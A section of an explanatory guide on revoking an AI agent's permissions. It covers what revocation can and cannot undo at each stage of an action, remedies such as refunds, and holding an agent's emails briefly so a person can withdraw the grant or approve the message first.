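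### What no method can undo

How much a revocation can achieve depends on how far the action has progressed, as Zhou and Zhang point out.

| Stage | What revocation can still do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent hasn't sent the request | Prevent the effect | |
| The service has accepted it | Prevent the effect, if the service can cancel or rechecks | Stop a service that does neither |
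| Nobody knows the outcome | Block a retry | Show whether the original request succeeded |
| The effect has happened | Prevent a repeat | Reverse it |
| Someone has received the information | Prevent further disclosure by the agent | Make the recipient forget it |

If the outcome is unknown, somebody has to check with the service what happened to the original request. Services differ in whether they can report the status of a request, cancel it or recognise a repeat of it, and many can do only some of these. The team should find out which a service offers before letting an agent use it for anything important.

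Some effects have a remedy. A shop can refund a purchase, and the developer can put the previous version back on staging. The remedy needs its own permission, which the team can prepare in advance, as with the restore-only grant for the database conversion.

A disclosure can't be undone, and Zhou and Zhang note that a refund doesn't reverse it. If the agent has emailed a customer list to the wrong person, deleting the agent's copy doesn't remove the recipient's. Even after its read access ends, the agent can also use data it has read but not passed on in any later action for which it still has permission.

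If an action can't be undone, the team can delay the point at which it becomes final. For example, the mail server could hold every message from an agent for two minutes and check the grant again before sending it. A developer who notices a mistake after 90 seconds could still stop the email by withdrawing the grant. The delay would be a nuisance in a conversation but hardly matter for a weekly report. It gives no protection if nobody is watching, so for the most damaging actions a person should approve the exact message before it is sent.
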